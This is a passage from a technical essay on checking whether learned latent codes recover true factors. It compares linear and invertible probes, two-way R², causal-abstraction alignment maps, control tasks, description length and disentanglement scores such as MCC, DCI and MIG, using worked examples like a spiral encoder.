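a = ½ E[r² cos(πr)] ≈ 0.049

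b = ½ E[r² sin(πr)] ≈ −0.097

Both covariances are small because the cosine and the sine change sign as r grows, so contributions from points at different distances cancel. The two codes are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the best linear weights equal these covariances. The best linear probe therefore predicts z1 as 0.049 y1 − 0.097 y2 and explains about 1.2% of the variance (R² = a² + b² ≈ 0.0024 + 0.0094 ≈ 0.012). By symmetry, the result for z2 is the same.

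A flexible invertible map can do far better, because it only has to rotate each point back by πr. With enough layers and labels, its R² approaches 1. A faster spiral would need more labels, because its bands are narrower and the labelled points must be dense enough to capture them.

### What the second direction adds

An ordinary probe can predict the factors without using every part of the latent vector. Suppose again that the rescaled encoder gains a third code for background brightness. A probe still reaches R² = 1 for both factors, since its weight on the brightness code can be zero. Predicting the codes from the factors gives R² = 1 for the first two codes and 0 for the third, because the factors contain no information about brightness.

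The lossy encoder has the opposite problem. Its only code is z1, so the factors predict the latent vector perfectly. From latents to factors, R² is 1 for z1 and 0 for z2. A paper that reported only the prediction from factors to latents would give a perfect score to an encoder that had lost half of the factors. If the maps can be nonlinear, this can happen even when there are as many codes as factors. For example, the factors determine the codes (z1², z2) exactly, but the codes don't preserve the sign of z1, and the best prediction of z1 from them has an R² of 0.

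For linear fits, if the factors are uncorrelated with each other and so are the codes, R² summed over the factors equals R² summed over the codes. In the brightness example both sums are 2, but one average is 2/2 and the other is 2/3. When m = d, the averages are also equal, so the second direction adds nothing. The second direction matters when m and d differ, the coordinates are correlated, or the map is nonlinear.

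There are two ways to compute the backward score, and they can give very different numbers. One is to invert the fitted map. Least squares shrinks its predictions when the fit is imperfect, so the inverse map stretches its own. For one factor and one code, a forward R² of q becomes a backward R² of 2 − 1/q. A forward score of 0.95 hardly changes, 0.8 becomes 0.75, 0.5 becomes 0, and the spiral's 0.012 becomes about −80. The other way is to fit a separate regression in each direction, which gives each direction its best score but doesn't guarantee that the two maps undo each other. In that case, a useful check is to map held-out latent vectors to factors and back, and report how far they land from where they started.

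### Where no one-to-one map exists

Sometimes the check fails because of the shape of the spaces, even though the encoder has done nothing wrong.

Usually m differs from d, and no continuous one-to-one map exists between regions of spaces with different dimensions. Trained models often have far more codes than factors. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), for example, uses an encoder with 192 dimensions, and one of its test tasks is a robot arm with two joints. A common remedy is to run an invertible network on all m codes, compare d of its outputs with the factors and leave the rest as spare coordinates, as Gonoskov does. But the spare coordinates can hold any information the factors leave out, so the forward score is no stricter than an ordinary probe's. To make the test strict again, a researcher can set the spare coordinates to a constant and run the network backwards from the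 true factors. If this recovers the original latent vectors, the codes contained nothing beyond the factors.

Klindt and colleagues point out that when there are fewer codes than factors, their theory does not determine which factors the codes retain, or whether several factors share the same directions.

Angles are a second obstacle. An encoder can represent an angle θ well as the two codes cos θ and sin θ, which put every input on a circle, but the label is usually a number from 0 to 2π. No continuous bijection exists between a circle and an interval, because removing an interior point splits the interval while removing a point from the circle leaves it connected. Any continuous map from the codes to the label must therefore run from 2π back to 0 somewhere. If it does so over 5 per cent of the circle, R² is about 0.95, which looks like slight noise even though errors near the seam reach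 180 degrees. A linear probe does worse: for evenly spread angles, its R² is 6/π², or about 0.61, even when the code is flawless. Replacing the label with the pair (cos θ, sin θ) solves the problem, and even the linear probe then has an R² of 1.

Discrete factors have a similar problem. If a factor is one of seven shapes, a continuous invertible map would have to send a whole region of latent space to seven isolated values. The shapes are also numbered arbitrarily, so any R² computed from those numbers is arbitrary too. A classifier is the natural replacement for the map from codes to shapes. For the reverse direction, one can measure how much the codes vary among inputs of the same shape.

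These two obstacles are one reason to let a factor occupy several codes. *CITRIS* (2022), a method that learns from video with recorded interventions, assigns a group of codes to each factor and an extra group to whatever belongs to no factor. According to the paper, circular angles and factors with many categories can have simpler distributions when they get more dimensions.

A high average R² can also hide a small fold, where the encoder sends two different factor values to one latent vector. If a simulator is available, researchers can look for folds directly. Gonoskov requires the Jacobian determinant of the composed map, which measures how much the map stretches small volumes, to stay above a positive constant. This makes the map one-to-one near each point, but it may still send distant points to the same place. For example, doubling every angle in a ring has a determinant of 2 everywhere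 but sends opposite points to the same place. Gonoskov also uses winding numbers, which count how many times the image of a closed loop goes round a point. A bijection gives 1 or −1, but the doubled ring gives 2. The spiral passes both tests because it preserves area and the image of every circle about the origin winds round it once.

### Published protocols and how many labels they use

*CITRIS* contains an early version of the check and also uses an invertible network for a different purpose. One variant first trains an ordinary autoencoder and freezes it. A normalizing flow, which is the invertible network, then rearranges the autoencoder's codes so that each group responds to one factor. The flow learns from a record of which factors the simulator overrode at each step, without seeing the factors' values. Because the flow is invertible, it loses no information, and the original decoder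 still works without retraining. The 2023 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* adds that the method needs interventions on exactly one of two factors to separate them.

After training, the encoder is frozen, and for each group of codes a small network learns to predict all the factors from that group. *CITRIS* reports the average R² for the factor that belongs to the group, and the average of the highest R² for any other factor. The test images have independent factors, unlike the training videos. On rendered images of a teapot, the version with the flow scored 0.98 and 0.01, while SlowVAE, an earlier method that assumes independent factors, scored 0.65 and 0.20. The second number shows mixing that a probe on the whole latent vector would miss. For the rotated encoder, both numbers would be 0.5.

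*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) uses much the same method. It freezes the encoders, trains one probe network per group of codes, and measures R² on factors from randomly sampled configurations. Like *CITRIS*, it measures how well latents predict factors, so it doesn't test whether a group contains other information.

How many labels such a fit needs is the main question in the experiments of Fokkema and colleagues. They took a pretrained CITRIS encoder with 32 codes, shuffled the groups, and tried to recover the pairing and the curves from between 10 and 10,000 labelled images:

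| Labels | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pairings, splines | 64% | 35% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| R², straight lines | −0.35 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| R², splines | −0.33 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| R², neural networks | −0.17 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

A hundred labels were enough to match codes to factors, but the fitted curves kept improving up to at least a thousand. With ten labels, every method predicted worse than always guessing the average. More flexible maps also need more data to show their advantage. On a synthetic dataset with ten factors, straight lines reached an R² of 0.56 from ten labels, while splines reached only 0.08. With a hundred labels, splines were slightly ahead, at 0.78 against 0.77. A low score from a small labelled set is therefore weak evidence about the encoder unless the researcher also shows how the score changes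 with the number of labels.

The scores in the table level off well below 1, and labels can't fully explain why. *CITRIS* reports 0.89 for the same type of encoder on the same benchmark. The neural-network baseline of Fokkema and colleagues uses one network for each of the 32 codes, whereas *CITRIS* uses one for each group. Several factors in this benchmark are angles, which a single code can't represent without a discontinuity, so this difference probably explains part of the gap. R² values from different protocols are not comparable.

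The quality of the labels matters as well as their number. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tested whether 100 or 1,000 labelled images are enough to pick the best of many trained models. Researchers had previously used as many as 10,000. For two common disentanglement scores, 100 were enough, even when the labels were coarse or partly wrong. Fitting a map is harder than ranking models, however, and the effect of bad labels on the map can be calculated. Coarse labels do little harm, since rounding an evenly spread factor to five values keeps 96 per cent of its variance. But if a tenth of the labels are random, as in one of their settings, even a perfect map can't score above 0.9² = 0.81 against those labels.

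In *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026) try to recover a system's equations of motion from images or other high-dimensional observations. One of their datasets, a simulated predator-prey system, has 120 trajectories of 5,000 steps, with the true state known at every step. They pair learned variables with true ones by correlation, then fit maps in both directions. One small neural network per variable maps learned values to true ones, which lets them compare predicted trajectories. To rewrite the learned equations in terms of the true variables, they fit one polynomial per variable in the other direction.

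Trenta and colleagues' results show that bending can complicate the fitted equations even when the factors are separate. For two swinging pendulums, each with the true equation z̈ = −sin z, the codes from CITRIS were nearly disentangled, but the equations fitted to them still had many extra terms because a bent variable follows a more complicated law. Trenta and colleagues then added a step that learns one further curve per code and favours simple equations. For the first pendulum this gave z̈ = −0.27z − 0.61 sin(1.05z), which is close to the true equation. At z = 1 it gives −0.80, and the true value is −0.84.

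### LeJEPA and the two-way figures

Klindt and colleagues' study of LeJEPA is the most detailed recent use of the linear check. LeJEPA trains an encoder without labels, on pairs of related inputs such as neighbouring video frames. One part of its loss pulls the latent vectors of a pair together. The other keeps the distribution of all latent vectors close to a standard Gaussian, so that the encoder can't give every input the same vector.

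The theorem concerns independent Gaussian factors that each drift a little, at the same rate, between the two inputs of a pair. Among all encoders with Gaussian codes and m = d, those with the lowest loss are exactly the rotations and reflections of the true factors. The argument splits each code into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. If a factor has correlation ρ between the two inputs, the linear part has correlation ρ, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. Any nonlinear part therefore lowers the agreement within pairs.

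The spiral illustrates the argument. Its codes are perfectly Gaussian, so the second part of the loss doesn't penalize it. But only 0.012 of each code's variance is linear, and there is no quadratic part because the spiral maps opposite points to opposite points. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation within pairs is at most 0.012 × 0.9 + 0.988 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, compared with 0.9 for a rotation. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they study, only the Gaussian distribution gives this guarantee.

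A rotation is all that the theorem promises, so the invertible matrix is the right family for testing it.

In the first test, Klindt and colleagues scrambled between 2 and 1,024 Gaussian factors with a network of coupling layers and trained an encoder of the same design. The linear R² from latents to factors stayed above 0.999 throughout. The setting was favourable because the encoder could invert the scrambling exactly. A linear probe on the scrambled data already reached between 0.73 and 0.78, so the encoder's improvement over this baseline was only about 0.22 to 0.27. With 64 or more factors, an alternative objective, InfoNCE, scored between 0.57 and 0.72, which is below the baseline.

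The second test used images of the two-joint arm. When the joint angles were Gaussian samples, R² reached 0.95 in both directions at ρ = 0.99. (In radians, fewer than 0.2 per cent of such angles lie beyond half a turn, so the seam hardly matters.) For comparison, Klindt and colleagues trained on frames from 10,000 episodes in which a control policy moved the arm, taken from the work of Maes and colleagues. The two inputs of a pair were a fixed number of frames apart:

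| Frames apart | Factors to latents | Latents to joint 1 | Latents to joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Probing only for the first joint, with frames two apart, would have given a respectable 0.73 and missed the failures in the other two columns. A linear probe recovers nothing of the second joint, and the joint angles do not linearly predict the codes. Even in the best case, with frames eight apart, the score is 0.50 in one direction and about 0.79 in the other. The two averages would be equal for least-squares fits to uncorrelated coordinates, so either the coordinates are correlated in the policy data or the fits did not carry over to the data used for scoring. The negative values suggest the latter, because a least-squares fit with a constant term can't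 do worse on its own data than predicting the mean.

The argument behind the theorem suggests one reason why the second joint disappears. Two frames apart, the first joint had a correlation of 0.999 and the second 0.996. A quadratic function of the first joint would have a correlation of about 0.999² = 0.998, which is higher than the second joint's, so encoding it instead of the second joint lowers the part of the loss that compares pairs. At 64 frames apart the order is reversed (0.915² = 0.84 for the quadratic function, 0.86 for the second joint), and the second joint is readable again. This comparison is only rough, because the policy data are not Gaussian and the other part of the loss works against nonlinear codes. Klindt and colleagues list unequal correlations and the wrapping of angles at the joint limits among several ways these data violate the assumptions.

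The policy data are closer to what a robot would record, so the lower scores are more relevant in practice. The check is still necessary when a model succeeds at its task. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) decoded the true state from three world models trained for control and separately tested whether their predictions followed the real dynamics. High reward did not imply faithful latent dynamics, particularly when the models learned from pixels.

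## How much freedom the map may have before the test is empty

With coupling layers, every encoder that kept both factors passed with an R² of about 1, even the spiral. This suggests a general objection to learned one-to-one maps:

1. If an encoder loses nothing about the factors and has as many codes as there are factors, some bijection leads from the latent vectors back to the factors.
2. A flexible enough map can approximate that bijection.
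3. A pass therefore shows only that the information survived, which may also be true of an untrained network or of the raw input.

### Checking the premises

The bijection is h⁻¹, and its existence does not depend on training. For example, an encoder might rotate the two factors by a random angle and then pass each code through a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. Both steps are reversible, so the encoder is a bijection before any training.

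The same holds for raw inputs. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) used about a million photographs of a robot arm with seven known factors. Neural-network probes scored 0.99 out of 1 when predicting the factors from either a VAE's codes or the pixels, though nobody would conclude that a photograph has recovered the arm's angles.

A flexible map may fail to approximate the bijection in practice, because real maps have a limited size and researchers fit them to limited data. Noise also limits how well a map can recover the factors. If each code carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, undoing the rotation on the rotated encoder still gives an R² of 0.99. Undoing the turn on the spiral gives about 0.89, because an error in a point's distance from the centre becomes an error in its angle that is π times as large. If the spiral turned ten times as fast, the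 typical error would be half a turn, and no map could recover a point's direction.

If the map is very flexible, passing the test therefore rules out only encoders that have lost a factor, like the lossy one, or that scramble the factors too finely for the map to undo, given the noise and the available labelled data.

### Alignment maps and interchange interventions

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this argument for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The paper's main example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of vectors, and the right answer is "true" if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes v1 (whether the first pair matches), then v2 (whether the second pair matches), and then compares v1 with v2.

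If a network works this way, overwriting v1 inside it should change its answer just as overwriting v1 changes the algorithm's. An interchange intervention tests this in four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and record the activations of one layer for both.
2. Apply an alignment map φ, which is a learned bijection from the activations to new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for v1, some for v2, and the rest are spare.
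3. Replace the base's v1 coordinates with the source's.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ and let the network finish its computation.

Suppose both pairs are equal in the base, but the first pair is unequal in the source. After the swap, the algorithm compares "unequal" with "equal" and returns "false", so the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing scores about 50 per cent on this task.

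The alignment map φ does the same job as the map T from latents to factors, but φ has to change what the network does, while T only has to predict the factors. It would therefore seem much harder for an arbitrary φ to pass the test.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues proved that it is not harder if φ can be any bijection. For every algorithm and every network, an alignment map with perfect accuracy exists under five assumptions:

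- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Distinct inputs stay distinct in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can be reached from some activation vector.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof relies on the fact that one real number can encode any amount of detail. For example, 0.3572 encodes both 0.37 and 0.52 by taking digits from each in turn. The constructed φ gives every coordinate enough detail to identify the whole input, so the algorithm's variables can be computed from whichever coordinates represent them. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. Since no input determines the value of φ⁻¹ at that combination, φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused activation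 vector that leads to the algorithm's answer. There are always enough such vectors to keep the map one-to-one.

The resulting map is in effect a lookup table for every possible swap. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from data.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through their small trained networks and found no two with the same activations. Language models with large vocabularies can be unable to produce every output, but this seems to be rare. The last assumption is that the network solves the task. This excludes untrained networks, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

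### What the maps did in practice

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest only selects neurons. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations. The nonlinear map is a reversible residual network, which is closely related to the coupling layers, and they could vary its size.

On hierarchical equality, they trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm described above was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores v1 and v2. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared. The most complex map still scored over 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

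The second task is indirect object identification in language models. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with random weights all four reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy under nonlinear maps.

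Limiting the size of the map did separate trained from untrained networks. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the first checkpoint on. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. The small equality networks showed the same trend.

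Sutter and colleagues ran another experiment in which they knew the right answer. They trained small networks on a logic task and forced each to use one of two algorithms, which give the same outputs but compute different intermediate variables. In the layer where the training had placed the variables, linear maps scored perfectly for the algorithm the network used and only about 75 or 65 per cent for the other. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both, so they could not show which algorithm the network used.

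One algorithm, which copies the first of the four vectors into its inner variable, stayed near 50 per cent accuracy with every map. The information was still in the network, but training had compressed it. Among inputs with the same values of v1 and v2, the closest pair was 0.085 apart at the input and 0.0003 apart in the third layer. With 1.28 million training swaps, the nonlinear map could not reach 55 per cent even on the swaps it was fitted to. With 1,000 swaps, it exceeded 99 per cent on them, presumably by memorising. The test can therefore fail because the map is too small, as well as pass because it is too large.

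### Why the maps work on unseen data

A lookup table should fail on new inputs, but the learned maps did well on held-out data, even for untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues say they don't know why.

One of their own experiments partly answers this. In the language task, the test sentences were new but reused names from the fitting sentences. When they used separate sets of names for fitting and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but the trained model still reached perfect accuracy with the nonlinear map and fairly high accuracy with the linear map. A likely explanation is that the map on the untrained model learned to recognise each name and computed the order itself, whereas the trained model already represented the order independently of the names.

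*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to support a general reply. It accepts that every network implements every algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the system does in new circumstances, and that an artificial map is unlikely to do so.

For a latent space, the equivalent test is to fit the map on one region of the factors and score it on another. On the rotated encoder, a linear map fitted to points within distance 1 of the centre is also exact outside that region. On the spiral, fitting coupling layers to the same points doesn't ensure that they keep rotating points at the right rate farther out. However, the encoder itself may behave differently in the new region, so either the map or the encoder could be responsible for a low score.

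### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. The best argument for it is the experiment with two known algorithms, where only the restricted maps could distinguish the two. The restriction also makes practical sense, since a network's next layer begins with weighted sums and can easily use any information a linear map can extract.

A test restricted to linear maps misses curved codes. On the spiral, the best linear map has an R² of 0.012, so a researcher who tried only linear maps would wrongly report that the encoder had lost both factors. Trained networks have curved codes too. Sutter and colleagues cite work that found days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix in language models.

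Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. If the neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, then "the man" has the values (−2, −1) and "the woman" has (2, −1). An alignment map rotates these values by 45 degrees, so the first coordinate becomes their sum divided by √2. Copying that coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" and undoing the rotation gives (0, 1), and the model continues with "are" instead of "is". Gender then appears to control the verb, although it doesn't in normal use.

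*Parasite Features* reports such false features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The problem arises with swaps, not with predicting a factor from frozen codes. But it shows that restricting a map to be linear does not guarantee that passing the test is meaningful.

### Plotting accuracy against map size

Instead of choosing one size of map, a researcher can fit a series of maps and plot the error of each against its size. Eastwood and colleagues turn this curve into a score called explicitness:

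E = 1 − A / (½ (κmax − κmin)(ℓb − ℓ*))

Here κmin and κmax are the smallest and largest probe sizes, ℓb is the error from always guessing the mean, and ℓ* is the lowest possible error, usually 0. A is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its lowest value, from the smallest probe to the one that reaches that value. E is 1 if the smallest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the error falls from ℓb to ℓ* in a straight line.

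If the smallest probe is linear, the rotated encoder has E = 1. For the spiral, suppose we test five evenly spaced probe sizes and only the two largest probes can undo the turn. The errors, as shares of the variance, are then 0.988, 0.988, 0.988, 0 and 0. The area is 2.47, the denominator is 2, and E is about −0.2. The two encoders keep the same information, but their curves differ clearly. For the factor that the lossy encoder drops, the curve is flat, which also gives E = 1, so explicitness is meaningful only alongside the lowest error.

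The explicitness score is useful in practice. Across 30 encoders, Eastwood and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between this score and the performance of linear probes on 14 other tasks.

A weakness of the explicitness score is that there is no agreed way to measure the size of a map. In the robot-arm experiment, raw pixels had an explicitness of 0.82 with neural-network probes and the VAE's codes had 0.71, although pixels are not the tidier representation. Eastwood and colleagues counted only the parameters beyond those of a linear probe, which favours pixels because a linear probe on thousands of pixels is already large. The score also depends on the type of probe. A linear mixture of the true factors scored 1.0 with neural networks but 0.72 with random forests, which handle mixtures badly because they split the data on one code at a time.

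### Description length and the number of labels

The number of labelled points needed to fit a map is another measure of how much the map contributes to the match. With two factors and two codes, a linear map has six unknown numbers. Each labelled point supplies two equations, so three points are enough for the rotated encoder if there is no noise. A flexible map for the spiral needs points in every band.

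Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine this effort with accuracy in one number. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the latent vectors. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the message needs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to compute the length:

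- Online coding sends the labels in sequence. A probe trained on the labels sent so far predicts the next one, and that label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it.
- Variational coding adds the cost of describing the probe's parameters to the cost of the labels that the probe does not predict.

Suppose we want to send 1,000 labels, each recording whether z1 is positive. Without a probe, this takes 1,000 bits. If a probe guesses for the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145 bits, or about 113 bits. If it needs 800 labels before it improves, the total is about 803 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the first found a much simpler relation. *EigenNoise* (2022) uses description length because random vectors sometimes match pretrained ones on accuracy alone.

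A simple code with a lot of noise may also have the same description length as a clean code that is badly scrambled, so the number alone may not reveal the cause. Description length also depends on the probe, as label counts do. Someone who already suspects a spiral can use a family of maps that rotate each point back by an angle of c times its distance from the centre, where c is the only unknown and a few labelled points are enough to find it. Measured with this family, the spiral is as simple as the rotated encoder.

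### Subtracting the score on random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure the map's flexibility directly by giving it a task with nothing meaningful to find. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control:

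| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have done nearly as well with meaningless labels. Its score is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Using a smaller network and training on fewer sentences both helped. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not help consistently.

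Continuous factors need a different control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the inputs and reports 1 minus the ratio of the error on the real values to the error on the shuffled ones. But if no input occurs twice, even the most flexible map trained on shuffled values can't predict the values of held-out inputs better than chance, so the comparison doesn't measure flexibility.

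A better control uses random labels but always gives the same factor values the same label. With two factors, a researcher can divide the range of each into ten equally likely parts, which gives 100 cells, and then shuffle the cells, moving each one intact. A linear map on the rotated encoder scores 1 on the true factors and close to 0 on the shuffled ones. Coupling layers score about 1 on the true factors of the spiral, but with enough layers and labels they can also score well on the shuffled ones. In that case, the high score on the true factors shows only that the latent space retains the information about them.

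The control can also be designed to test for a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states of two language models will succeed when patched in. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe might score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position preserves this shortcut but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

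*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high control score may reflect a rich representation rather than an overly powerful probe. The random labels depend on the word, and the vector usually identifies the word, so the representation already carries information about the labels. The same objection applies to the tiles, because any encoder that keeps the factors also keeps the positions of the rearranged cells. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing maps on one encoder. It is riskier for comparing encoders, because an encoder that identifies its inputs more clearly can score worse.

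### A rule for reporting

All these measures depend on the family of maps, and the one-parameter family for the spiral shows how easily a researcher can choose a convenient one after seeing the latent space. Researchers should therefore name the families beforehand, along with their sizes, the number of labels and the R² that counts as a pass. They then fit the families in order, from the weakest to the most flexible, to the trained network and to the same network with random weights. For each network, they report the weakest family that passes. One curve per code and an invertible matrix need separate entries, because neither family contains the other.

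With a threshold of 0.95, the rotated encoder passes with an invertible matrix. The untrained leaky ReLU encoder fails with a matrix, because the best linear map reaches an R² of 0.80, but it passes with coupling layers. If training had turned this untrained encoder into the rotated one, the weakest family that passes would have changed from coupling layers to matrices, which would be evidence that training made the factors easier to read. If training had produced the spiral instead, the network would still need coupling layers, and passing would not be evidence that training had organised the factors.

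## Disentanglement scores and what each one measures

Most papers report one or two standard scores rather than which families of maps an encoder passes. Each score reduces the comparison of factors and codes to a single number. The common ones are the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), linear R², the DCI scores and the mutual information gap (MIG). They measure different kinds of match, so an encoder can score close to 1 on one metric and close to 0 on another.

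Joshi and colleagues counted which scores were used in 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and on causal representation learning, which aims to recover factors that influence each other. MCC was the most common, with 25 papers, followed by R² with 9 and DCI with 2. None used MIG, but that partly reflects the search terms, because MIG is still used elsewhere. For example, *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports both MIG and DCI for an image model.

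### How the scores work

To compute MCC, a researcher correlates every factor with every code, takes absolute values, and pairs factors with codes one to one so that the total is as large as possible:

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σi |corr(zi, yπ(i))|

Here yj is the j-th code and π is the pairing. If m and d differ, the average usually covers only the pairs that exist. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC equals 1 only if each code is a rescaled factor. With Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, MCC also equals 1 if each code always rises or always falls with its factor, even if the relationship is nonlinear.

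Linear R² is calculated by fitting a linear probe from all the codes to each factor, then averaging the R² values across factors. It tests whether the codes are an invertible linear mixture of the factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) matches its scores to its theorems, using MCC for recovering single factors and R² for recovering a whole group.

The DCI scores come from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They train one probe per factor and record how important each code is to it. For a linear probe, the importance Qij of code i for factor j is the absolute size of its weight, with all variables scaled to variance 1. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the code. Three scores follow:

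- Disentanglement (DCI-D) measures whether each code matters for only one factor. Divide each code's importances by their sum to get shares pij, and compute Di = 1 + Σj pij logd pij. This is 1 if one factor has the whole share and 0 if all factors have equal shares. DCI-D is the average of the Di, weighted by each code's total importance.
- Completeness measures whether each factor needs only one code. The formula is the same, but with the shares taken over codes and the logarithm to base m.
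- Informativeness is how well the probes predict the factors. Eastwood and Williams report the prediction error, while other papers use R².

Suppose an encoder represents each of two angles by its cosine and sine. With a flexible probe, each of the four codes matters for only one angle, so DCI-D is 1. If an angle's two codes are equally important, completeness is only 1 − log 2/log 4 = 0.5. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) uses angles to argue against requiring one code per factor.

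MIG, introduced in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), needs no probe. It uses mutual information, I(z; y), which measures how much knowing y reduces the uncertainty about z. For each factor, find the two codes with the highest mutual information, subtract the second value from the first, and divide by the factor's entropy H, its total uncertainty:

MIG = (1/d) · Σi [I(zi; yfirst) − I(zi; ysecond)] / H(zi)

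The subtraction lowers the score when two codes carry the same factor, as happens after a rotation. Continuous values have to be sorted into bins before the score can be computed. Locatello and colleagues use 10,000 points and 20 bins per code. The choice of bins can affect the score more than the encoder does. If the bins have equal width, more than 90 per cent of the values of the code z1³ fall into the two middle bins, so the code appears to carry little information about z1 even though it determines z1 exactly.

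MIG tests whether each factor is captured by a single code, even if that code also captures other factors. *FAVAE* (2019) warns that MIG can therefore be high when one code collects all the factors. For example, take two factors, z1 and z2, with whole-number values from 0 to 9, a first code equal to 10z1 + z2, and a second code that never changes. The first code determines both factors, so MIG is 1 if every value of that code has its own bin. With 20 bins, MIG is 0.65 because each bin covers five values of z2. DCI-D with a flexible probe would be about 0, since the only useful code predicts both factors.

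### The example encoders

The table gives the scores of the four example encoders, assuming unlimited data, a linear probe without a penalty, and bins with equal numbers of points. It also includes the bent encoder (z1³, z2) and a mixed encoder with the codes 2z1 + z2 and z1 + 2z2.

| Encoder | MCC (Pearson) | Linear R² | DCI-D | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bent | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
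| Mixed | 0.894 | 1 | 0.08 | about 0.2 |
| Rotated | 0.707 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spiral | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | near 0 |
| Lossy | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The lossy encoder gets a perfect MCC because MCC counts only matched pairs, and the encoder's one code matches z1. Its DCI-D is also perfect, because a factor that no code predicts adds no importance to the calculation. Only linear R² and MIG show that half of the factors are missing. The MIG is 0.5 if the missing second code is counted as zero.

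The lowest MCC that any rotation of two uncorrelated factors can get is 0.707, which may look like a partial success. With 16 factors, a rotation can score as low as 0.25, so an MCC below 1 is hard to interpret without knowing the number of factors, d.

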